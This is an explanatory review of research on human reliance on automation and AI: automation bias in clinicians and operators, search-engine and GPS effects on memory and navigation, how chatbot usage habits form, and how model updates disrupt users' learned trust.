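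Expertise partly protects people from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The experiment had no group that saw errors from the start, so it doesn't show how much the first ten suggestions contributed to these drops.

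It is also unclear how much of this is specific to machines. Gaube and colleagues, cited in *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, found that inaccurate advice made physicians' diagnoses worse whether it supposedly came from an AI system or a radiologist. Skitka concluded that automation bias was unique to automated settings, but she compared an automated aid with no aid, and a fallible human assistant might have had much the same effect. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that the word "over-reliance" suggests a single cause when many mechanisms can produce these errors, and that the usual responses, training and new procedures, address only some of them.

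### How often should a good monitor look?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised a more basic objection. An operator with several displays can't watch them all at once and ought to look least often at the ones that rarely need attention. An operator who follows the best possible schedule will still miss some failures, so a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. To prove it, a researcher has to specify how often a good operator would look at a display and then show that the operator being studied looked less often.

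In Skitka's simulator, for example, a gauge that went into the red returned to normal after ten seconds if nobody pressed the button. A person who glanced at it every thirty seconds, without fail, would catch only a third of these events. To catch them all, they would have to look three times as often, and each glance would take their eyes off the steering. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the same things as the paralegal's decision to check a letter, and most of the classic experiments did not specify the consequences of missing an event.

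*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies this test to a multi-task flight simulation with one automated task. Its model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention and finds the one with the lowest penalty, which is the same whatever the automation's reliability. By this standard, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they should have, but they became more efficient over time. If a long run of good performance had made them complacent, one would expect their efficiency to fall. This result depends on the penalties in the model, but it is a good reason not to treat poor detection as proof that people's monitoring had deteriorated.

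Other findings hold up better. Students without Skitka's aid caught 97% of the six events it would have missed, and they did about as well at the main task, steering, as the students who had it. The aided students may have saved some effort, but they didn't report working less hard.

The evidence on commission errors is even stronger. A wrong directive refers to a particular gauge or marker, so an operator can check it with one glance instead of watching continuously. About one directive in sixteen was wrong, so a glance was worth making if the effort it took was less than about 6% of the harm from an error. In the second experiment, the crews ordered to verify every directive fell well short of that explicit standard. Bahner and colleagues measured checking directly, instead of inferring it from mistakes, by comparing what operators checked with the information needed to confirm each diagnosis.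 This standard was demanding, since a sensible operator might not confirm every diagnosis from a good aid.

Moray and Inagaki's objection therefore weakens the claim that operators were careless more than the claim that automation made them miss things.

### Physicians with flawed AI advice

Recent trials have given professionals language-model advice that contained deliberate errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) alongside their usual resources. The researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations for a randomly chosen half of the physicians. According to NEJM Clinician's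 *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in each group chose to consult ChatGPT.

Physicians who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other physicians, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group. If the entire difference in reasoning scores came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points.

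That is a large effect for a group with recent training, but it isn't all automation bias. The comparison group received error-free AI advice rather than no advice, so a physician who recognised and ignored a flawed recommendation still lacked the help that a correct one gave the other group. The trial shows that physicians do much worse with bad advice than with good advice, but it can't separate those whom the errors misled from those who only lacked correct advice. Half the recommendations were also wrong, far more than a physician would usually meet, and physicians had little chance to learn the error rate over six cases.

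A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), let all 72 physicians consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained significant errors in three of the six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a rating and a traffic light for each case, based on the judgements of three other kinds of language model. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Skitka's "Verify" message had no such effect, and one likely reason is that it appeared with every directive, right or wrong. The traffic light showed physicians which recommendations to doubt, though it can only do so when the other models don't make the same mistake.

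### From alarms to conversation

People clearly make commission errors with chatbots as they did with cockpit aids, but divided attention may not explain the errors with chatbots. In the 1993 experiment, the effect of constant reliability disappeared when people had only one task. The physicians in the 2025 trial had over twelve minutes per case and no manual task to do at the same time, yet their diagnoses were still much worse when the advice was wrong. A chatbot gives reasons as well as recommendations, so it can also mislead someone who is paying full attention.

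In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied how physicians used an assistant that searches medical literature and cites its sources. Forty-six physicians, nearly all of them fully qualified, each answered 16 questions about skin disease. They first answered alone, then saw the assistant's answer, judged whether each citation supported it, and gave a final answer. The researchers did not plant any errors in the assistant's answers. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong initial answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

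In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the assistant was wrong. When physicians saw no support for the assistant's answer in the citations, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one citation supported the assistant, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the comparison was not randomized. Physicians who already had doubts may have been readier to find support for the assistant's answer. Relying on the citations was still reasonable, since the assistant was right on 93% of the questions where most of the physicians who gave a rating saw support, and on 66% of the others.

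The gauges in Skitka's study were independent of the aid and always accurate, so anyone who looked at them and believed them would have avoided every commission error. Chanda and colleagues' study required physicians to look at evidence, but the assistant had selected that evidence. For chatbot users, infrequent checking is therefore only part of the problem, because some checks make a wrong answer more convincing.

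Omission errors take a different form with chatbots, whose users aren't usually waiting for an alarm. If the assistant leaves a penalty clause out of a contract summary, nothing on the screen prompts the paralegal to look for one. The trials of physicians mostly measured how people respond to wrong answers, so they provide much less evidence about responses to incomplete ones.

Studies that plant errors also don't show how often professionals adopt AI output in ordinary work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared clinical notes by physicians who had a chatbot's help with notes by those who didn't. A classifier could barely tell the two apart, and there were no significant differences in history-taking, examinations, diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The paper calls this compelling evidence that physicians did not directly adopt the chatbot's content.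 It is good evidence against wholesale copying, but a physician who accepts a chatbot's correct diagnosis may write the same note as one who reached it alone.

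## What do search engines and satellite navigation show about long-term reliance?

In most of the automation experiments, people used an unfamiliar aid for an hour or two. Search engines and satellite navigation (GPS) have been everyday tools for about two decades, so studies of their users should be able to detect effects that take years to build up. But researchers have rarely followed users for that long. Many of the best-known experiments on search took place in a single sitting, and a widely discussed study of GPS retested only 13 people.

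### What people remember when they can look it up

In an influential 2011 study in *Science*, Sparrow, Liu and Wegner ran four experiments to find out whether people now rely on computers and the internet to remember things for them, as they rely on other people. They drew on the theory of transactive memory, which holds that people who are close to each other divide up the work of remembering. McGill University's *Digital amnesia has been exaggerated* gives the example of a husband who relies on his wife to remember a friend's birthday.

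Three of the experiments tested memory directly. In one, people typed trivia statements, such as "an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain", into a computer. Those who believed the computer would erase the statements recalled more of them afterwards than those who believed it would save them. Telling people to remember the statements made no clear difference. In another, people were best at recognising the statements they thought the computer had erased. In the third, people learned which folder held each statement, and they were better at naming the folder than at recalling the statement. But the folder test was easier, because each question included a hint about the statement and there were only a few folders to choose from.

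It often makes sense not to memorise information that will still be available tomorrow, and people seem to consider how safely it is stored. In a 2021 paper with Schooler, the psychologist Benjamin Storm reported that people remember saved information less well than deleted information if they think the saving process is reliable. Storm and Stone had reported in 2015 that saving information can help people learn and remember new material.

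The remaining experiment tested whether a hard question makes people think of the internet. Participants answered easy or hard trivia questions. Then, while holding a six-digit number in mind, they saw words in blue or red and pressed a key to show the colour of each. A word that is already on someone's mind should distract them from its colour and slow them down. After hard questions, people were especially slow with words such as "Google". This became known as the "Google Stroop effect", after a classic colour-naming task.

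Later researchers couldn't reproduce this result. Camerer and colleagues (2018) found no significant effect with 234 participants. Sparrow objected that they had repeated words, made people memorise a number only once per block, and used computer terms from 2006. Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*, changed the design to meet these objections. After hard questions, the 89 people in his main analysis took 821 milliseconds to respond to internet words and 825 to respond to other words. Overall, his data were about five times as likely if the effect didn't exist as if it did.

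Hesselmann also noticed that the original paper's main result rested on four words, each of which a participant saw only once after the hard questions. These problems affect the colour-naming experiment but not the three memory experiments. People may still have a habit of searching, since 73% of those who answered Hesselmann's question about it said they would normally look up a hard question online.

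Gong and Yang (2024), in *Google effects on memory*, pooled 35 comparisons from 22 articles, with 30,889 participants, and found a moderate average effect. They also averaged the effects within five groups of studies, on a scale where 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The average was 0.39 for studies of behaviour (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.61), 0.73 for cognitive load and 0.91 for people's confidence in their own thinking and memory. The results for the other two groups were compatible with no effect.

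These averages are hard to interpret because the studies measured very different things. The articles in Gong and Yang's groups include one on smartphone-based memory training for older adults and one comparing reading exams on screen and on paper, neither of which is about relying on a search engine. The individual effects ranged from −0.85 to 4.38, and the highest would be extraordinarily large for almost any psychological experiment. Gong and Yang left out unpublished work and judged publication bias only from the symmetry of a plot.

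Some of their conclusions have even less support. They report that the effect is stronger on phones than on computers, and weaker for people who know more, but show no analysis for either claim. They also say North Americans are especially susceptible, but the coefficient they cite is negative, which on their scale appears to mean a smaller effect. Their paper is reasonable evidence that studies in this area tend to find some effect, but not that search engines have weakened people's memories.

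### Does searching lead to more searching?

Storm, Stone and Benjamin (2017) tested more directly whether searching becomes a habit. One group answered difficult trivia questions from memory, and another used Google. Both groups then answered easier questions, choosing whether to use memory or Google. According to Cision's *How the Internet is increasingly taking over human memory*, the people who had used Google for the difficult questions were significantly more likely to use it for the easier ones, and they spent less time consulting their memories.

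UC Santa Cruz's *Study finds that the more you Google, the more likely you are to keep Googling* (2016) reports that the effect persisted even when the researchers made Google less appealing by having participants get up from a sofa and use an old, slow iPod touch. This looks like a habit, but the participants had answered only one set of questions, so they may have just carried on with a method that had recently worked.

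Bittner and Storm (2021), in *Online Search Begets Online Search, but Not Always Inflated Metacognitive Judgments*, replicated the result, which they call the "internet fixation effect". One possible explanation is that searching makes people underrate their own memories. In *Investigating the Metacognitive Mechanisms Underlying the Internet Fixation Effect*, Bittner and Storm (2022) looked for evidence of this in four experiments and found none. So people can come to rely more on a tool without a measurable fall in their confidence in themselves, and a questionnaire about confidence could miss the increased reliance.

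Simply having internet access may also make people less willing to rely on their own knowledge, according to a 2015 study by Ferguson, McLean and Risko, reported in Neuroscience News' *Internet Access Makes Us Less Willing to Rely on Knowledge*.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Short-term Internet search using makes people rely on search engines*, had students practise searching for more than an hour a day for six days. Before and after the training, the students lay in a brain scanner and tried to recall answers they had looked up, with a few unfamiliar questions mixed in. The 31 who finished reported a stronger urge to search when they saw the unfamiliar questions after training (an average rating of 4.48, up from 3.66). Wang and colleagues conclude that the training made people dependent on search engines. But they had no control group, so the rise could have come from repeating the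 test. The students may also have thought of searching simply because they had spent six days being paid to do it. The study measured only the urge to search, not actual searching.

None of these studies shows over-reliance, because Google is usually right about trivia and a search takes only seconds. For many people, the only downside of searching for an easy answer is losing those seconds and a chance to practise remembering it.

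Ranking errors matter because people rely on the order when they choose among search results. In 2007, Pan and colleagues tracked college students' eyes as they used Google, sometimes after changing the order of the results. The students strongly favoured links near the top, even when the descriptions there were less relevant. Their trust in the ranking was reasonable, since Google normally puts relevant pages first. But when the order was worse, they found what they needed less often, even though they examined the results more carefully.

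### Mistaking access for knowledge

People who look something up may also overestimate how much they know. Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) had people search online for explanations, such as how a zipper works, while a control group read the same text without searching. The World Economic Forum's *How the internet makes us feel smarter than we are* (2015) reports that those who had searched then rated their understanding of unrelated subjects substantially higher than the control group did. This happened even when their searches hadn't turned up a full answer, so learning the answer can't be the only cause.

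According to Medical Xpress (2015), the effect shrank or disappeared when the researchers gave people a link to the source or asked about their own lives, which the internet usually can't help with. Fisher and colleagues conclude that searching makes people confuse what they can find with what they know. If so, people may also check answers less often, because they have less reason to do so on a subject they believe they understand.

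It isn't clear how robust this effect is. In the same work that replicated the fixation effect, Bittner and Storm found no conclusive evidence that searching changes people's judgements of their own knowledge. But PsyPost's *People attribute information they found online to their own memory* describes an experiment with results consistent with Fisher's. People answered questions using either Google or a direct link to the relevant Wikipedia page. They later saw 50 of those questions and 20 new ones, and said whether they had answered each from their own knowledge or from the internet. Google users were less accurate, and more often credited their own memory with an answer they had found online. The researchers' explanation is that reading through a Wikipedia page reminds people that the information came from somewhere else.

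Searching may also affect what people know, though the evidence is preliminary and mixed. Across three experiments, Bittner and Storm (2024) found in *Internet-Use-Induced Forgetting* that searching online could make people forget related material they had studied on paper. But Stone, James and Storm (2020) suggest in *Searching the Internet Potentiates the Learning of Searched Information* that searching can help people learn what they search for.

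### What happened to drivers who used GPS?

People learn less about a route when they follow GPS than when someone has shown them the way. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, describe an experiment by Ishikawa and colleagues in which people walked six routes. Some used GPS, some used a map, and some had walked each route once with a guide. At the end of each walk, the GPS users were worse than the guided walkers at pointing back to the start and drawing the route they had taken.

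Dahmani and Bohbot wanted to know whether years of GPS use also affect how people find their way without it. They tested 50 drivers aged 19 to 35 who all drove in Montreal at least four days a week. Each driver estimated their lifetime hours of GPS use, reported how often they relied on it and how dependent on it they felt, and rated their own sense of direction.

The drivers then explored two virtual mazes, each with paths leading out from a central platform into a landscape with landmarks. In the first, they saw pairs of paths and had to learn which path in each pair led to an object. They could learn where that path lay in relation to the landmarks, which builds a mental map and depends on the hippocampus, a part of the brain. They could also learn a response, such as "go left when I see the pyramids", which is more like following GPS directions.

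To tell these strategies apart, Dahmani and Bohbot rearranged the pairs without moving the objects. Drivers who had learned a response would now tend to go wrong, while those with a mental map could still find the right path. They ran this test twice, and the second round also showed whether people had learned from their mistakes in the first. In the second maze, the drivers had to find objects on some of the paths, then draw a map and say which landmarks they had noticed and used.

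About three years later, 13 of the drivers repeated the tests. The table shows how GPS use correlated with some of the results. A correlation of −1 would mean that scores always fell as GPS use rose, and 0 would mean no relationship. An asterisk marks results that the researchers counted as statistically significant.

| Measure | Lifetime GPS hours and score (50 drivers) | GPS hours since first test and change in score (13 drivers) |
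|---|---|---|
| Attempts needed to learn the first maze | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Attempts needed to learn the second maze | −0.12 | 0.16 |
| First round with rearranged paths | −0.22* | 0.05 |
| Second round with rearranged paths | −0.08 | −0.68* |
| Map drawing | −0.22* | −0.52* |
| Landmarks noticed | −0.26* | −0.57 |
| Landmarks used | −0.21* | −0.32* |

Among the 50 drivers, heavier GPS users learned both mazes about as quickly as the others but tended to notice fewer landmarks, draw poorer maps and rely less on a mental map. These relationships are weak. The strongest, between GPS use and landmarks noticed, accounts for about 7% of the variation between drivers.

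The correlations among the 13 returning drivers are larger but much less certain. For the second round with rearranged paths, the confidence interval runs from −0.91 to −0.10, from a nearly perfect relationship to a negligible one. The two groups of results also don't match well, since lifetime use was related to the first round and later use to the second. The researchers calculated dozens of correlations, some of which would look significant by chance. They argue that bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the data, corrects for this, but using it to calculate a separate interval for each correlation does not.

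### Which came first?

Dahmani and Bohbot argue against the possibility that people use GPS more because their spatial memory is poor. If people were using GPS to compensate, they say, those who used it most should rate their own sense of direction as worse, but lifetime GPS hours were almost unrelated to these ratings (r = 0.07). Drivers who used GPS more between the two tests also did not report a greater decline in their sense of direction. Dahmani and Bohbot conclude that GPS use probably caused the decline in spatial memory, but they warn against strong conclusions because the follow-up was small.

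The argument depends on self-ratings being a good guide to ability, which they weren't in this study. They were unrelated to performance in the second maze. In the first maze, drivers who rated themselves highly learned faster but did worse after the paths changed. A driver could therefore have a poor spatial memory, use GPS a lot because of it and still report a good sense of direction. The evidence from the follow-up is weaker still, because the correlation between GPS use and changes in self-rating had a confidence interval of −0.92 to 0.98, which is compatible with a strong relationship in either direction or none at all.

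A larger study also casts doubt on the claim that people don't use GPS to compensate for a poor sense of direction. In *How is GPS used?*, Topete, He and colleagues (2024) asked 249 people how often they used GPS for turn-by-turn directions, planning a route, estimating time and traffic, and finding services such as petrol stations. People who rated their own sense of direction as worse used turn-by-turn directions more (r = −0.46). Using GPS for time and traffic estimates was not significantly related to sense of direction. This makes sense, because a driver with a perfect mental map still wouldn't know about a crash on the motorway.

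Sixty-one of these people also learned the layout of a virtual campus. Those who felt more dependent on GPS tended to do worse (r = −0.34), but none of the four specific uses of GPS was significantly related to performance. Topete and colleagues point out that they can't tell from their data whether GPS weakens navigation, poor navigators turn to GPS, or both.

People reported using GPS most often for time and traffic, and using every function less in places they knew better, whether their sense of direction was good or poor. If these reports are accurate, many people use GPS for what they don't know instead of following it blindly, which is close to calibrated reliance. The Montreal study measured lifetime hours of GPS use, which would group someone who checks the traffic on a familiar commute with someone who needs directions for every turn.

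### A different strategy or a lost ability?

In studies of both search engines and satellite navigation, people tend to learn what they need to use the tool. They remember where a fact is stored but not the fact itself, or follow the turns without learning the layout of the area. This is a change of strategy, and it becomes a loss of ability only if people try to use the old strategy when they need it and no longer can.

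Nobody told the Montreal drivers to build a mental map, so their results mostly show which strategy they preferred. Dahmani and Bohbot also looked separately at the 17 people who had used a spatial strategy from the start. If GPS had damaged the ability to build a mental map, heavier users in this group should still have done worse. The heavier users noticed fewer landmarks (r = −0.37), but no other measure was significantly related to GPS use. Dahmani and Bohbot take this as evidence that GPS affects ability as well as strategy, which is too strong a conclusion from one significant result among 17 people.

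Yan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Does global positioning system-based navigation dependency make your sense of direction poor?*, tested 108 students on a different task. The students had fifteen seconds to study a marked building in a three-dimensional street scene, then had to find it on a rotated map seen from above. Those who felt more dependent on GPS were no less accurate and no slower. In city scenes they looked at more points before finding the building (r = 0.25), which may mean they searched less efficiently. The task didn't involve learning a layout by travelling through it, so these findings don't contradict the Montreal results, but they suggest that any harm from GPS use is not to spatial ability in general.

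A better test would randomly assign people to use GPS or go without it for several months, then ask both groups to learn a new area unaided. Some participants would be told to build a mental map and given time to practise. If the GPS users quickly caught up, they would mainly have changed strategy. If they stayed behind despite trying, that would be much better evidence of lost ability. The same distinction applies when a study takes away people's AI assistants, since they may do worse because they have lost a skill or are out of the habit of using it.

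### How a chatbot differs

A search engine supplies sources and a GPS supplies a route, but a chatbot can also supply reasoning and judgement. Suppose the paralegal wants to know whether a new rule on notice periods applies to a contract. A search engine can find the rule, but she still has to read it and decide. A chatbot can tell her that the rule applies, explain why and draft the letter to the client. If she relies on search for years, she may remember fewer rules but will keep practising how to apply them. Relying on the chatbot may give her less of that practice, which she needs to catch its mistakes.

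Mistakes are also easier to notice with GPS than with an AI assistant. A driver with no mental map of the city can see that she has arrived at a warehouse instead of a hotel, but a bad legal argument from an assistant may have no visible consequence for months.

Familiarity may also do less to reduce reliance on a chatbot than on GPS. People in Topete's study used GPS less on routes they knew, partly because a route stays the same and a driver can eventually remember it. Each contract is different, so the paralegal can't replace the assistant by remembering its last answer. She would have to learn the method behind the answers. She can ask the chatbot to explain the method or set her an exercise, but she can also get the finished letter without doing either.

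Chatbots may either increase or reduce people's tendency to mistake access to information for knowledge. If the act of searching causes this confusion, as Fisher and colleagues argue, a chatbot might reduce it by doing the searching itself. But if people forget where an answer came from because it arrived quickly and without much context, as in the comparison of Google with Wikipedia, a chatbot could make the confusion worse. Chatbots also explain things in plain language, and someone who finds an explanation easy to follow may think they could have produced it themselves.

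## How quickly do chatbot habits form, and what unsettles them?

Two large studies published in 2026 found that people settle early into a way of using a chatbot and then change it little. Both used chat logs, which record every conversation and let researchers compare someone's first request with their fiftieth. Researchers who studied search engines and GPS mostly had to rely on single sittings or on people's estimates of their own use.

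### Newcomers who look like learners

The first is Hicke and Tomlinson's study of Bing Copilot, whose users changed much more as a group than individually. The logs didn't show which conversation was a user's first, so the researchers excluded everyone who had used Copilot between January and March 2024 and treated people who first appeared after that as new. They then drew two samples covering April to September. One represented the whole population, with about 1,000 conversations a day chosen regardless of user. The other followed 11,905 people through all their conversations, with roughly equal numbers who had used Copilot on one day, two days and so on up to fifty or more.

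Hicke and Tomlinson divided each person's history into quarters and compared the first with the last. Average sentence length, their measure of message complexity, rose by 6–10%, and task completion rose by only 0–2%. Differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as these changes within individuals, and about three times as large as the changes across the whole population. The average number of messages per conversation rose by about half across the population, but it fell within the histories of people who used Copilot on 11 to 25 days.

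The average request can get longer even if no user changes their habits. Suppose 100 people use an assistant in April, and all of them write ten-word requests. By September they still write ten-word requests, but another 100 people have joined who write twenty-word requests. The average has risen from ten words to fifteen, so it would look as if people were learning to write fuller requests.

To test whether newcomers explained the trend, Hicke and Tomlinson looked at people who had used Copilot on only one to four days, and grouped them by when they started. Later starters differed from earlier ones in the same ways that all users in September differed from all users in April. These people had hardly had time to learn anything from Copilot, so the trend must have come mainly from who was joining. But someone new to Copilot in September 2024 may already have used ChatGPT for a year, so newcomers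 could have learned some of their different habits on other chatbots, which Microsoft's logs don't cover.

Comparing heavy users with light ones can lead to the same mistake. Heavy users wrote more complex messages and did more professional work, but they already differed from light users in their earliest conversations, so practice alone doesn't explain the gap.

Individual users did come to use Copilot for fewer purposes and subjects, about 10–30% fewer in the last quarter of their histories than in the first. They seem to have tried various things and then kept to the ones they found useful. The small rise in task completion is weaker evidence, because a language model judged whether each task was complete, and when the two researchers labelled a sample themselves, they agreed with each other only 62% of the time. Many of the "incomplete" conversations also had no real task, such as those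 in which the user had just typed "Hi".

### How people phrase their requests

Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied wording in more detail. They used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their chats. Their sample had 139,535 sessions from 7,955 users between April 2023 and May 2024. They analysed only the opening message of each session, because later messages depend on the chatbot's replies.

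Someone who asks for a Python program on Monday and song lyrics on Tuesday has changed the task but perhaps not the way they ask. To separate the two, the researchers used a version of WildChat that splits each opening message into the request, any supporting context (such as a pasted article), any role the user gives the model, and the remaining wording. If the paralegal types "Please summarise this lease" and pastes in the lease, "please" is the wording, "summarise this lease" is the request, and the lease is the context. If she types "Please draft a letter to the landlord" the next day, the request is new but the wording is almost the same.

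A language model then converted each piece of text into a long list of numbers, in such a way that similar texts get similar numbers. This let the researchers measure how far apart two wordings or two requests were. They counted one as a new type if it was far enough from everything the user had written before. For the 2,032 most regular users, these formulas fitted the averages almost perfectly:

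types of request ≈ 0.65 × sessions + 0.90

types of wording ≈ ln(sessions + 0.77) + 0.45

After 5 sessions, the average user had made about 4 types of request, using about 2 types of wording. After 20 sessions, the average user had made about 14 types of request, using about 3.5 types of wording. The number of wording types grew logarithmically, so people kept finding new ones, but more and more rarely.

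When the researchers shuffled each user's sessions into a random order, the growing similarity nearly disappeared, so it isn't just a side effect of having more sessions to compare. Each user also settled on their own wording. If everyone were gradually discovering the best way to ask, different users' wordings should have become more alike, and they didn't.

The steady supply of new requests can be consistent with Hicke and Tomlinson's finding that people narrowed what they used Copilot for, because the two studies measured different things. Hicke and Tomlinson sorted conversations into nine broad purposes and thirty subjects, while Zhu and colleagues compared the text of the requests. Someone who stops using it to create images and plan trips but asks for summaries of increasingly varied documents would be narrowing by the first measure and still exploring by the second.

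### Do the first sessions shape the later ones?

Zhu and colleagues also checked whether words from a user's first five sessions came back later. The table shows some of their results for regular users.

| Word or phrase | Later frequency if used in first five sessions | Later frequency if not | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "hi" | 21% | 0.4% | 49.4 |
| "help" | 17% | 1.0% | 16.3 |
| "please" | 29% | 2.5% | 11.5 |
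| "can you" | 23% | 2.0% | 11.5 |
| "I" | 23% | 4.0% | 5.7 |
| A comma (for comparison) | 23% | 9.5% | 2.4 |

Each of the thirteen words and phrases tested was later about 5 to 50 times as frequent among people who had used it early as among those who had not.

The researchers call this "priming", which suggests that the early sessions caused the later ones. A simpler explanation is that polite people say "please" from the start and keep saying it. The researchers tried to rule this out with a statistical model that gives each user their own baseline tendency to use a word. But whether someone said "please" in their first five sessions is fixed for each user and is also good evidence of how polite they already were, so the model can't separate the effect of those sessions from the user's existing politeness. To do that, researchers would have to randomly vary people's first sessions, for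 instance by showing newcomers different example prompts, and see whether the difference lasted. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that chat logs can't support causal conclusions.

The researchers also found that people whose early wordings were more varied kept using the service for longer, and they suggest that designers show newcomers a wider range of ways to ask. That may be worth trying, but the same caution applies to this finding, because curious people may simply be more likely both to experiment and to stay.

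People can also repeat a wording without having formed a habit in the psychological sense. Lally's volunteers took a median of 66 days to approach peak automaticity, whereas these users had nearly settled after five sessions. Many of them may have found a phrasing that worked well enough and seen no reason to look for another. A chatbot gives a plausible answer to almost any request, so a poor prompt rarely fails obviously enough to make someone reconsider it.

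WildChat's users are unusual, too. Hicke and Tomlinson found that they resembled Copilot's heaviest users more than its typical ones. For *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, Suh and Chang (2026) trained a program to predict which of seven collections a conversation came from, using only the user's messages. It was right 53% of the time, compared with 14% by chance. Zhu and colleagues also had to identify people by anonymised internet address. A regular user who changed networks would look like a newcomer with settled habits, which would make habits seem to form faster than they do.

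Both datasets also date from 2023 and 2024, before most people had used an assistant that could carry out long tasks by itself. They record how people phrase their requests, but not whether people believe the answers. The paralegal could type "summarise this contract" in the same words all year, even if they opened every contract at the start and none by the end.

### Does a new model make people experiment again?

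WildChat's operators added GPT-4 about six months after they began offering GPT-3.5, so Zhu and colleagues could study how people with settled habits respond to a new model. They found 246 people who had used both for more than three sessions. Each person worded their prompts very similarly across their last few GPT-3.5 sessions. The wording in their first few GPT-4 sessions differed from this earlier wording about as much as a beginner's early prompts differ from one another.

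The researchers describe this as a return to exploration, which would fit with Wood and Neal's students, who lost everyday habits when they moved to a new university. But the researchers compared people's old wordings with their new ones, which shows that people moved away from their old phrasing but not whether they tried many new phrases or just switched to another fixed one. The 246 people had also chosen to try GPT-4, perhaps because they had a new kind of task in mind, and the researchers didn't compare them with similar people who stayed with GPT-3.5.

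They also knew they were using a different model. When a developer updates a model without changing the interface, users may have no reason to reconsider their habits.

### How a more accurate model can lead to more mistakes

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, studied this problem before chatbots were common. They give the example of a doctor who uses a system that predicts which patients will return to hospital. It is right 95% of the time, and over a year she learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a system that is right 98% of the time but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, where the doctor is used to trusting the predictions.

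To measure how far an update preserves what users have learned, the researchers define a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases that both the old and new models get right ÷ cases that the old model gets right

A score of 1 means the update introduces no new errors, and a score of 0 means the new model fails wherever the old one succeeded.

Suppose the paralegal has an assistant extract 80 notice periods and 20 penalty clauses from a batch of contracts. The old model gets every notice period right but only half of the penalty clauses. She has learned this, so she checks all the penalty clauses, catches every error, and accepts the notice periods unchecked. The vendor could install either of two updates. Update A gets five more penalty clauses right and makes no new mistakes. Update B gets every penalty clause right but gets five notice periods wrong.

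| Model | Notice periods right | Penalty clauses right | Accuracy | Compatibility | Errors she misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 80 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 90% | – | 0 |
| Update A | 80 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 95% | 90 ÷ 90 = 1.00 | 0 |
| Update B | 75 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 95% | 85 ÷ 90 = 0.94 | 5 |

The two updates are equally accurate, but with update B she checks twenty penalty clauses for nothing and misses five wrong notice periods. Even a score as high as 0.94 can do harm if the new errors occur where the user has stopped checking, though it would do none to a user who checked everything. Bansal and colleagues therefore also define a personal test, which requires the new model to stay right only in the cases where the old one was right and that user trusted it. This test is easier to pass than a perfect score of 1.

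They tested the idea with a game in which online workers decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI named Marvin. Workers earned four cents for accepting correct advice and lost sixteen for accepting wrong advice. They could also have the right answer computed for them, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so workers who always accepted its advice would break even on average. To make money, they had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

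Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. When the update added no new kinds of error, the workers earned more. When it moved the errors to different objects, they did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin until they learned the new pattern. This second update hurt people who had learned when to trust the AI, but someone who had blindly accepted everything would have gained from either update, because that strategy earns about a cent a round at 85% accuracy.

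These workers saw their score after every round, so they could find Marvin's new weak spots within minutes. The paralegal, who gets no feedback on notice periods she doesn't check, could go on missing errors for months.

Incompatible updates also seem to be common unless developers take steps to avoid them. Bansal and colleagues trained models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The second model predicted better in all six tests, but its compatibility with the first ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. Their remedy is to change what training penalises:

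new loss = ordinary loss + *λ* × (loss on cases the old model got right)

The larger *λ* is, the more heavily training penalizes new errors. The researchers could usually gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility could reduce accuracy considerably. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the method by fitting updates to each user's history to try to improve this trade-off.

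The score is harder to apply to a chatbot, because two accurate summaries can include different things. Telling people about an update is simpler. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update made it worse, and other research in which just announcing an update helped repair trust after failures.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

Users may not notice that a model now makes errors in different places, but they quickly notice when its personality changes. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). Many users protested that the new model was colder, and some said they had lost a friend.

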